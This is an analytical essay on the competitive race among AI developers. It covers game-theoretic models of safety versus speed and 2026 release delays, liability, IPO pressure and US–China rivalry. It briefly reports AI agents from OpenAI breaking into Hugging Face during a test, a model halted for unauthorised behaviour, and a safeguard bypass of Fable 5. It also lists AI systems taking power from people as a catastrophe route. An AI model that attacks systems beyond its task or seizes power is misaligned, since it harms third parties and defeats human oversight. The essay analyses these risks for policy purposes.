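*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

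A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much each team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader wins safely with probability s, so the follower gets s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

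s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level s to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or chooses complete safety if the lead is larger than e. This matches the paper's formula. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower never wins this race, but the closer it is to the leader, the less safe the leader can be without losing.

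Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table applies their formulas to teams with e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 75% |

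Adding teams usually raises the risk because the top two are then likely to be closer together. Information about where the teams stand also raises it. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. Without any information, it can only choose a level of safety that suits the average case.

Both results have exceptions. If enmity is low and the teams' capabilities differ little, the race can be safer when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own. If capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. In that case only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and capabilities of up to 5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

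### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a simpler game that leaves out capability, two developers each choose once, either to wait for more testing or to release early. The payoffs are invented.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 10 | −2 |
| Developer releases early | 12 | 4 |

The developer does better by releasing early whatever its rival does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the rival waits, and 4 instead of −2 if the rival releases early. The rival reasons the same way, so both release early and get 4, although each would get 10 if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait does not help, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

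Suppose the law makes anyone who releases early pay 4 more in liability. The payoff from releasing early falls from 12 to 8 if the rival waits, and from 4 to 0 if the rival also releases early. A developer that expects its rival to wait now prefers to wait too, because 10 is more than 8. But if it expects the rival to release early, it still does better by releasing early (0 is more than −2). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It is stable for both to wait or for both to release early, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other. If a developer thinks its rival will wait with probability q, waiting is worth 12q − 2 and releasing early is worth 8q, so waiting is better if q is above one half.

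The size of the liability, L, determines which game they are playing.

| Liability for early release | Type of game | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Release early |
| Between 2 and 6 | Stag hunt | Wait if q is above (6 − L)/4 |
| More than 6 | Waiting is always better | Wait |

L is the amount a developer expects to pay on average. If courts would impose the penalty only half the time, the penalty has to be set at 8 to have the effect of 4. Someone also has to define "early", which is difficult when developers disagree about how much testing a model needs.

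Compensating a developer that waits while its rival releases works less well. A payment of 7 would raise the waiting developer's payoff from −2 to 5, so it would no longer copy a rival's early release. But each developer would still prefer to release if the other waited, so one would probably release and the other would wait.

### When everyone shares the disaster

It seems natural that developers would slow down if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. In this model, first circulated in December 2025, whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and the first player wins a prize V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

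- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player that deploys, and
- −(1 − π)D for the player that waits.

The disaster term, D, is the same whether a player deploys or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. Deploying is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose π = 0.8, I = 8 and D = 100. Deploying is then better than following if the prize is worth more than 10, but it has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". With a prize of 20, the player that deploys expects to lose 12, but the one that follows expects to lose 20. A worse disaster widens the region. For example, doubling D raises the upper limit from 35 to 60 and leaves the lower one at 10.

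Players who trust themselves more than their rivals have even more reason to rush. If a player thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. According to Tan, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified their part in the race in roughly this way.

Two remedies follow from the model. A government could make the player that deploys an unsafe AI liable for 2D, the two players' combined loss from the disaster. Or the winner could give the loser part of the prize, about 42% on the figures above. Nobody could pay 2D after a global catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers post money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. Since nobody could post that much either, the proposal is more practical for serious but survivable disasters.

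The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy at the same risk. If neither deployed in the example with a prize of 20, each would get 0, which is better than losing 12. A player confident that its rival would wait would therefore wait too, as in the stag hunt. Tan replies that the race is already under way, so each player should expect the other to speed up. In a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan summarises, the players choose before the race has begun, and joint restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. The prospect of a worse disaster can therefore deter a race, but only if the players have some reason to expect restraint from each other.

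Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume, based on expert surveys, that an AI built in a race has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, relative to it. Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything and the more capable side usually wins.

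- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- If C is above about 8.9, both pause whatever they expect.

If the winner is less certain (σ = 0.2 instead of 0.1 in their notation), these limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race.

The two states can also choose differently. Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice, and C is 2. The front-runner then pauses, but the laggard keeps racing because it can win only by taking risks.

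Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters, opinion polls and government summits, but these are weak evidence of how leaders would weigh the danger against winning the race. The argument is also harder to apply to companies, which may give catastrophe less weight than a state would because their shareholders cannot lose more than they have invested.

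### Slowing down without an agreement

In the models so far, players choose only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two profit-maximising firms can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They avoid the risk by pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

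A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's advances. If the risk of disaster during a race is constant at λ, there are three cases:

- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, because the extra profit from advancing together outweighs the risk.
- When λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. The firms would both do better by pacing, but neither wants to pace while the other races.
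- When λ is above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by pacing for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so a permanent race is not stable.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advances at g = 0.9 instead, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less speed by waiting for it.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can speed up and build a lead before its rival sees the new model and responds. With the first set of values, a discount rate of 3 and λ = 0.9, pacing is stable only if firms discover each other's progress within about 0.6 units of time, a little over half the average time before a race ends in disaster. If λ is 0.6, they must do so within about 0.09 units. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by letting an outside evaluator track each firm's internal models.

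This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. But teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they can use information only to judge how much safety they need to give up. Firms that can respond to what they see can deter each other from speeding up. Real developers release AI models every few months, so they are probably more like these firms. Even so, Tan warns that transparency may cause a sprint near the end of a race, when a firm that is behind learns that its rival is about to win.

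### More than one prize

Most of these models have a single prize or finish line. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes this emphasis on winner-takes-all races and suggests that several advanced AI systems may coexist. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that rivals may copy, steal or independently rediscover a winner's capabilities. If so, losing one round matters less. This lowers e in the model of Armstrong and colleagues and gives the loser a share of the prize in Tan's, and both changes reduce the pressure to rush.

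Repeated releases can also make waiting stable without any liability. Suppose two developers play the original release game again and again, and each will wait until the other releases early, after which it will always release early itself. A developer that breaks the pattern gets 12 once and then 4 in every later round, instead of 10 in every round. If δ is again the weight given to the next round, waiting is worthwhile when

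10/(1 − δ) ≥ 12 + 4δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 0.25.

A developer that cares even moderately about the next round would wait to release its model. This depends on each developer being able to tell whether the other released early. Each can easily see when the other releases a model, but not how thoroughly the other tested it. Waiting also becomes less attractive if one release might win a permanent lead, because later rounds may then matter little.

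The models also assume that a disaster harms the developers, but the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 mostly harmed other organisations. A developer that bears little of the harm has less reason to be careful than the models assume. If the developer that deployed instead bears all the harm, the harm no longer cancels out in Tan's comparison. With the earlier figures, a developer would then deploy only for a prize of more than 35, even if it expected its rival to deploy.

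### What happens when a government halts one developer

Most of these models contain no government. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary, self-financed scheme partly because it assumes that no central authority exists to fund a regulator. Developers in the same country are subject to a government, but it may act against only one of them, as the US government did in June.

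In the original release game, suppose the government stops developer A from releasing early but leaves developer B alone. B knows that A will wait, but it still releases because it gets 12 by releasing and 10 by waiting. A gets −2. Without the halt, both would have released and got 4 each, so the halt gives B the lead.

If both developers already face a liability of 4, the same halt has the opposite effect. B gets 8 by releasing and 10 by waiting, so it waits. B's only reason to release early was the fear that A would, and the halt removes that fear.

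B may also wait if it expects the government to halt it next. Suppose there is no liability, but B believes that if it releases early, the government will halt it with probability h, which would reduce its payoff by 10. Releasing early is then worth 12 − 10h, so B waits if h is above 20%. OpenAI's acceptance of a limited release for GPT-5.6, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, fits this case, although OpenAI had other reasons to agree. A foreign developer beyond the government's reach would estimate h as close to zero and release early.

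A halt also changes the gaps between developers, which determine safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The examples below are invented, use e = 0.5, and assume that the halted developer drops out of the race.

| Capabilities of A, B and C | Risk with no halt | Risk if A is halted | Risk if B is halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0, 0.6 and 0.55 | 20% | 90% | 10% |

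In the first row, A and B are almost level, so halting either leaves a leader with plenty of time to be careful. In the second row, halting A replaces a comfortable leader with two close competitors. Halting the leader makes the race safer only if the gap between the second and third developers is larger than the gap between the first and second. Halting the second-placed developer never raises the risk in this model, but officials would find it hard to justify stopping a company just because it was close behind.

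A short halt can be worse than none. If A in the second row loses half of its 0.4 lead and then resumes, it still wins, but the risk rises from 20% to 60% because it has to give up more safety to stay ahead. This applies to orders that stop research, but the June order mainly stopped Anthropic from supplying two finished models, so it probably hurt the company's sales more than its capability.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how far rivals would slow down if one of three developers did. In the model, each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. In a race they each spend 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one developer cuts its share almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same very low share would reduce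 the risk to 6%, so one developer's restraint achieves only about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that racing developers spend 50%. The model concerns a developer that commits itself to slowing down, but a government order should affect rivals in much the same way if they expect it to last and don't fear an order of their own.

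The number of developers also affects how rivals respond when one developer slows down. A small slowdown improves each rival's chance of winning, so each rival has more to lose in a catastrophe but may also gain more from a little extra speed. In Gan's model, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer would be worth without it, where N is the number of developers. That threshold is three times with three developers and 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. Halting one developer is therefore more likely to make the others speed up when there are five developers than when there are three.

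A halt can still reduce danger for a time, even if the rivals keep racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on the most advanced firm, so stopping the leader holds the risk down until the follower catches up. The restraint lasts if the follower then slows down too. Otherwise, the leader has given up its position for a temporary gain in safety. In one of their numerical examples, slowing down while the rival keeps racing leaves the leader only about 1.5% worse off than racing, a loss that a government could in principle compensate.

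How long the safer period lasts depends on the size of the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper about rivalry between countries, estimates that a leader can pause alone for at most about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That figure largely reflects the model's assumed catch-up time. If the follower were a few weeks behind, officials would have only those weeks to fix the problem or bring the other developers under the same rule.

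## What competition has done to release decisions

Developers sometimes delay or hurry a model's release when no government has told them to. A competitor's plans can influence the decision at nearly every stage from the first tests to launch.

### The steps to a launch

A release usually involves five steps, though companies often repeat or overlap them.

1. Staff and outside testers measure what the model can do, including whether it could help someone break into a network or make a weapon. If a rival is about to launch, managers may give the testers fewer days.
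2. Engineers build safeguards to match the results. Strict safeguards also block some legitimate requests, so they cost more sales when a rival offers a similar model with looser ones.
3. Senior managers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide.
4. Government testers examine the model. In the United States this is voluntary, so a developer in a hurry can shorten it.
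5. The company chooses a launch date, a price and the first customers. It can bring the date forward to get ahead of a rival.

The third step leaves the most room for commercial arguments, because test results rarely settle whether a model is safe enough. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls on this question and cannot guarantee they will be right.

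Developers also use models internally before they launch them. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems. A developer that postpones a launch therefore loses sales but can still use the model to build the next one, whereas postponing training delays the next model.

### Safety policies that make allowance for rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out what the company must do before releasing a model with dangerous abilities. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

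The case for this clause is that withholding an ability does little to protect people if it is available elsewhere. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it pointed out that weaker models could reproduce what the Fable 5 bypass had unlocked. But the least careful developer could end up setting the standard for everyone, even if each of the others stays slightly stricter. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but it isn't evidence that the company has lowered them.

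In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that the change was overshadowed by that week's news about the Pentagon. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic would now pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other companies kept going.

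Kaplan's reasoning resembles the stag hunt, in which waiting is worthwhile only if the others are likely to wait too. The condition about leading also makes some sense in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a developer with a large lead can be more cautious. But the lead changes often, so a developer might meet this condition for only a few weeks at a time. If each of three closely matched companies thinks another is ahead, none of them has to pause.

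The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to assess its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and said automated tests had made its work on the later models more efficient. Automation can explain some of the difference, but people also need time to try unexpected attacks and think about the results.

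Competition can also change what a company's engineers work on. Qi (2026) recounts in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI in December 2025 after Google's Gemini beat ChatGPT on important benchmarks. OpenAI then moved resources away from other planned products to respond faster.

### Launches that come close together

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. The companies may have been reacting to each other, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

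Launches that coincide may have been timed to do so, but new models appear so often that some will coincide by chance. Models that reach the top of the capabilities index kept by the research institute Epoch AI stay there for a median of about seven weeks. If four developers each launched an important model every seven weeks, on random dates, chance alone would produce about one pair of same-day launches a year, and four or five pairs no more than two days apart. Companies also avoid weekends and holidays, which makes coincidences more likely.

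Even a deliberate response may have little effect on safety. If a company has finished testing a model and launches it a day early to share the headlines, it has changed only its publicity plan. The dates would be stronger evidence if they came with records showing that managers had cancelled tests or overruled a safety team.

Qi offers a reason to expect early launches. In this model, which has not been through peer review, two developers improve their products over time, but the first to release gets a larger share of the market, α. A developer that releases at time t earns

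e^(−rt) × (1 − e^(−γt)) × its market share,

where γ is how quickly the product improves and r is how quickly delay reduces the value of future profits. A developer with no rival should release at time (1/γ) ln((γ + r)/r). If γ is 0.1 and r is 0.01 a month, that is 24 months, by which time the product has reached 91% of its highest possible quality.

With a rival, a developer has to compare going first with waiting and taking the smaller share.

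| First developer's market share | When going first becomes worthwhile | Quality at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10.5 months | 65% |
| 60% | 7.2 months | 51% |

In this example, even a small advantage from going first more than halves the time spent on development. Qi also predicts that release dates will cluster, but the 2026 launches cannot confirm this, because launches this frequent would cluster by chance too. The model assumes that a better product is a safer one. That is reasonable for bugs and poor reliability, but Mythos needed more safeguards because it was better at hacking.

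### What developers held back

Developers also gave up time and sales in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which could use it to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. The public did not get a model of that class until Fable 5 in June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites Amodei's later estimate that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay is Anthropic's longest known, and it began in February, the same month the company dropped its promise to pause.

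By late June OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability. OpenAI would probably have reached that level anyway, since keeping Mythos from the public did not make OpenAI's engineers work faster. But Anthropic lost months in which it could have sold something nobody else had. The restriction also failed to keep out an unauthorised group, which used a contractor's access to reach the model on the day it was announced, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

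OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August it said it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models close to deployment, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. It still launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, though the pause may have delayed later models. It stopped training its most capable models again in September.

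On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, so that launch could not have been a response to the halt. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI had released its GPT-6.2 models by November, so it seems to have lost weeks at the frontier but remained one of the leading developers.

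Anthropic announced further delays on 30 November, and some coverage confused two of them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a model's release. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats training and release as separate decisions:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei's post announcing the essay ties the "at least six weeks" to this decision.
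- It also "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. Johnson quotes this passage, which sets no end date.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* correctly distinguishes the two. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

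Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety and security projects and has built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft. Smaller research projects will continue during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

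This is probably the same delay of more than a month that Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus. Tech Trenches reads it that way, and counting the two separately would exaggerate how much the company gave up.

| Held back | For how long | Likely cost to the developer | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of a Mythos-class model | February to June | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | OpenAI nearly caught up in hacking ability |
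| Some of OpenAI's training | Two weeks in August, longer for the largest run | Unknown; Astra still launched in September | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September; successors were out by November | Some weeks of sales and prestige | Google released four Gemini 4 models |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | A later arrival for that model | Too early to judge |
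| General release of some Anthropic models | No end date | Postponed sales | Too early to judge |

Rivals kept launching models during most of these gaps, but there is no good evidence that the gaps made them speed up. Those models usually took months to prepare and would have been ready anyway. In such a close race, a developer can lose its lead even if its rivals only keep to their schedules.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, the nonprofit that studied the Hugging Face attack, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about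 as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. The objection has some force, because some safety work, such as building better monitoring tools, could also help engineers train stronger models.

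### Revenue and the stock market

Delaying a release soon affects a developer's income. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before it published its prospectus, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Prices also fall quickly. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a developer that holds a model back for four months may have little time to charge a premium before people can get something similar for free.

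Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its precautions could cause it to fall behind less cautious competitors. Its quarterly revenue growth had already fallen from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to OpenAI's impressive Astra and partly to Anthropic's own products, including several Claude models that users disliked. The slowdown therefore can't be used to measure the effect of the Mythos delay, but it shows that a developer's growth can slow sharply within one quarter.

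The company's computing bills add to the pressure. A Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes puts its cloud commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, and the company cannot cancel most of them. Spread evenly, the payments would come to $5–7 billion every six weeks, whether or not the company was training a new model. It can use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, so a delay does not waste all that money. But it needs sales to keep growing to meet the payments.

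Anthropic is in no immediate danger of running out of money. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it raised more when it went public, so it could afford to train a model six weeks late. It has more reason to fear that customers will get used to a rival's product and stay with it.

A stock listing can affect release decisions because investors want growth. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises them to watch whether safeguards slow the company's products. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Wharton business professor David Hsu, who told CBS News that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety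 might not keep up.

But the listing also gives managers some protection from shareholders when they delay a model, though not from losing customers. The State of AI points out that risk factors are legal statements about what management believes could go wrong. Because Anthropic has warned investors that safety may reduce revenue, it can more easily answer a shareholder who complains when this happens. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also explains at the front that directors must balance profit against the public benefit, a duty that gives them a further defence.

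The pressure to release may be greatest shortly before a company lists its shares, when it wants a strong new product to show investors. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and announced its hold on general releases 11 days after trading began. Both dates seem to suit the listing, although the release also came 48 days after Anthropic's previous launch, an ordinary interval for a frontier developer. OpenAI, which has postponed its listing until 2027, may face the same pressure next year.

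### Why developers hold back

Concern for safety is the most natural explanation for a delay that is expensive, addresses a particular problem and goes beyond what anyone outside the company has demanded. The halt to GPT-6.1 Astra fits this description well, because OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns and the company lost a planned launch. Anthropic's training delay fits too. In June the company had said it would slow down only if its competitors verifiably did the same, but in November it postponed training without waiting for them.

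Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Zvi similarly writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that outside pressure has occasionally forced its decisions in ways that are hard to see.

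Fear of the government explains why developers delay releases better than it explains why they delay training. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market over a flaw in its safeguards and can do so again, so Anthropic has a practical reason to improve its classifiers before releasing anything stronger. OpenAI staggered the launch of GPT-5.6 after the government directly asked it to. But the government also wants to stay ahead of China, so a developer would have little reason to expect punishment for starting to train a model in November rather than January. The limits on Mythos Preview began two months before the June order, so the order can't explain them, though Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon by then.

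From outside, a voluntary pause can look much like a compulsory one. When a government shutdown in June cut off Anthropic's customers from two models, they lost access just as they might have if the company had withdrawn the models itself. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb suggests that a deliberate pause should apply to building the next model and begin before release, whereas a government shutdown withdraws a model that people already use. By that test, Anthropic's November decisions look voluntary.

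Liability gives developers a reason to limit who can use a model, since more users mean more chances that one will cause harm. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Anthropic would then have to pay much of the cost itself. Liability can also arise before release, as it did for OpenAI when its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. But as in Tan's model, no company could pay for the worst possible disasters.

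Being cautious also protects a developer only partly. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. A careful developer may therefore be harmed by a careless one's mistake, which weakens the financial case for being careful when others are not.

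The argument that Anthropic was seeking publicity rests mainly on timing. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for a stock listing, and three days later it called for an option to slow down AI development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out how close these dates were. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%. However, the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay.

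A company can be sincerely concerned about safety and also want publicity for its safety measures. Amodei wants responsible practices to attract recruits and customers, so that rivals copy them in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them to Anthropic. The approach works only for measures that people hear about. He acknowledges that it works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

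Publicity is a better explanation for why a company announces a delay than for why it delays. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, so nobody can check the six-week delay. It still believes that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has admitted outside evaluators since September, and they could check the schedule if the company let them see it.

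## How rivalry between states changes the bargain

Competition with China affects the terms the US government reaches with American AI developers. Holding back an American model may reduce the country's lead over China, and because the government relies on American companies to keep that lead, it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

### Who gains from the fear of China

This fear can help either side, depending on what the government is asking for. If officials want a developer to delay or limit a model, the developer can answer that China will use the time to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that OpenAI has made a similar argument against rules on copyrighted training material. If officials want access to a model, or want the developer to keep it secret, the same fear supports them. A government that thinks AI will decide the balance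 of power won't easily let a company's usage policy limit its army.

The bargaining model shows both effects, again with invented figures.

| Situation | p | c_G | c_D | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign rival | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Rival state, government wants a delay | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Rival state, government wants access | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.65 to 0.9 |

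In the second row, a fight would slow the developer and help the rival, so the government loses more by fighting and might accept a concession of only 0.1. In the third row, courts are more likely to defer to the government, and the issue matters more to the government than what it would lose in a fight, so the developer has to concede at least 0.65.

Developers can't easily use the first effect without strengthening the second. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing very powerful AI before authoritarian states do. A developer can believe this and still want limits on how a democracy uses AI, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. But officials can reply that the company itself has explained why the military needs the best model.

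The argument about lost time is also weaker against restricting releases than against stopping training. Even if the American lead is only six months, the 13-day limited release of GPT-5.6 equaled about 7% of it, and OpenAI's engineers could keep working on the next model throughout. A government that stopped training for three months would give up far more of its lead.

### The argument for racing

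Advocates of a race usually mean a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers who oppose racing, identify four assumptions behind the argument for it.

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power to dominate every other country.
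3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing or probably will.

If all four are true, restraint seems to forfeit the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is then better whatever the rival does. (They mean the numbers to show only the order of the outcomes.)

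Advocates add that AGI could cure diseases and increase growth, so people would benefit from having it sooner. They also argue that slowing down would do little for safety, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and to use in their work. Third, they argue that AI may soon speed up AI research. This matters most for the second assumption, since a lead of a few months would hardly let one country dominate the world if progress stayed steady.

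### The replies

One reply is that winning the race may not let a country dominate its rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent, and other researchers' view that spies would soon erase any lead. If either view is right, a country could lose the race and remain safe. This reply is plausible but hard to test before anyone has built a superintelligent system.

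Another reply is that racing is dangerous even for the winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which it could lead to catastrophe:

- AI systems with goals of their own take power from people.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate others.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid disruptions wear down society until it collapses.
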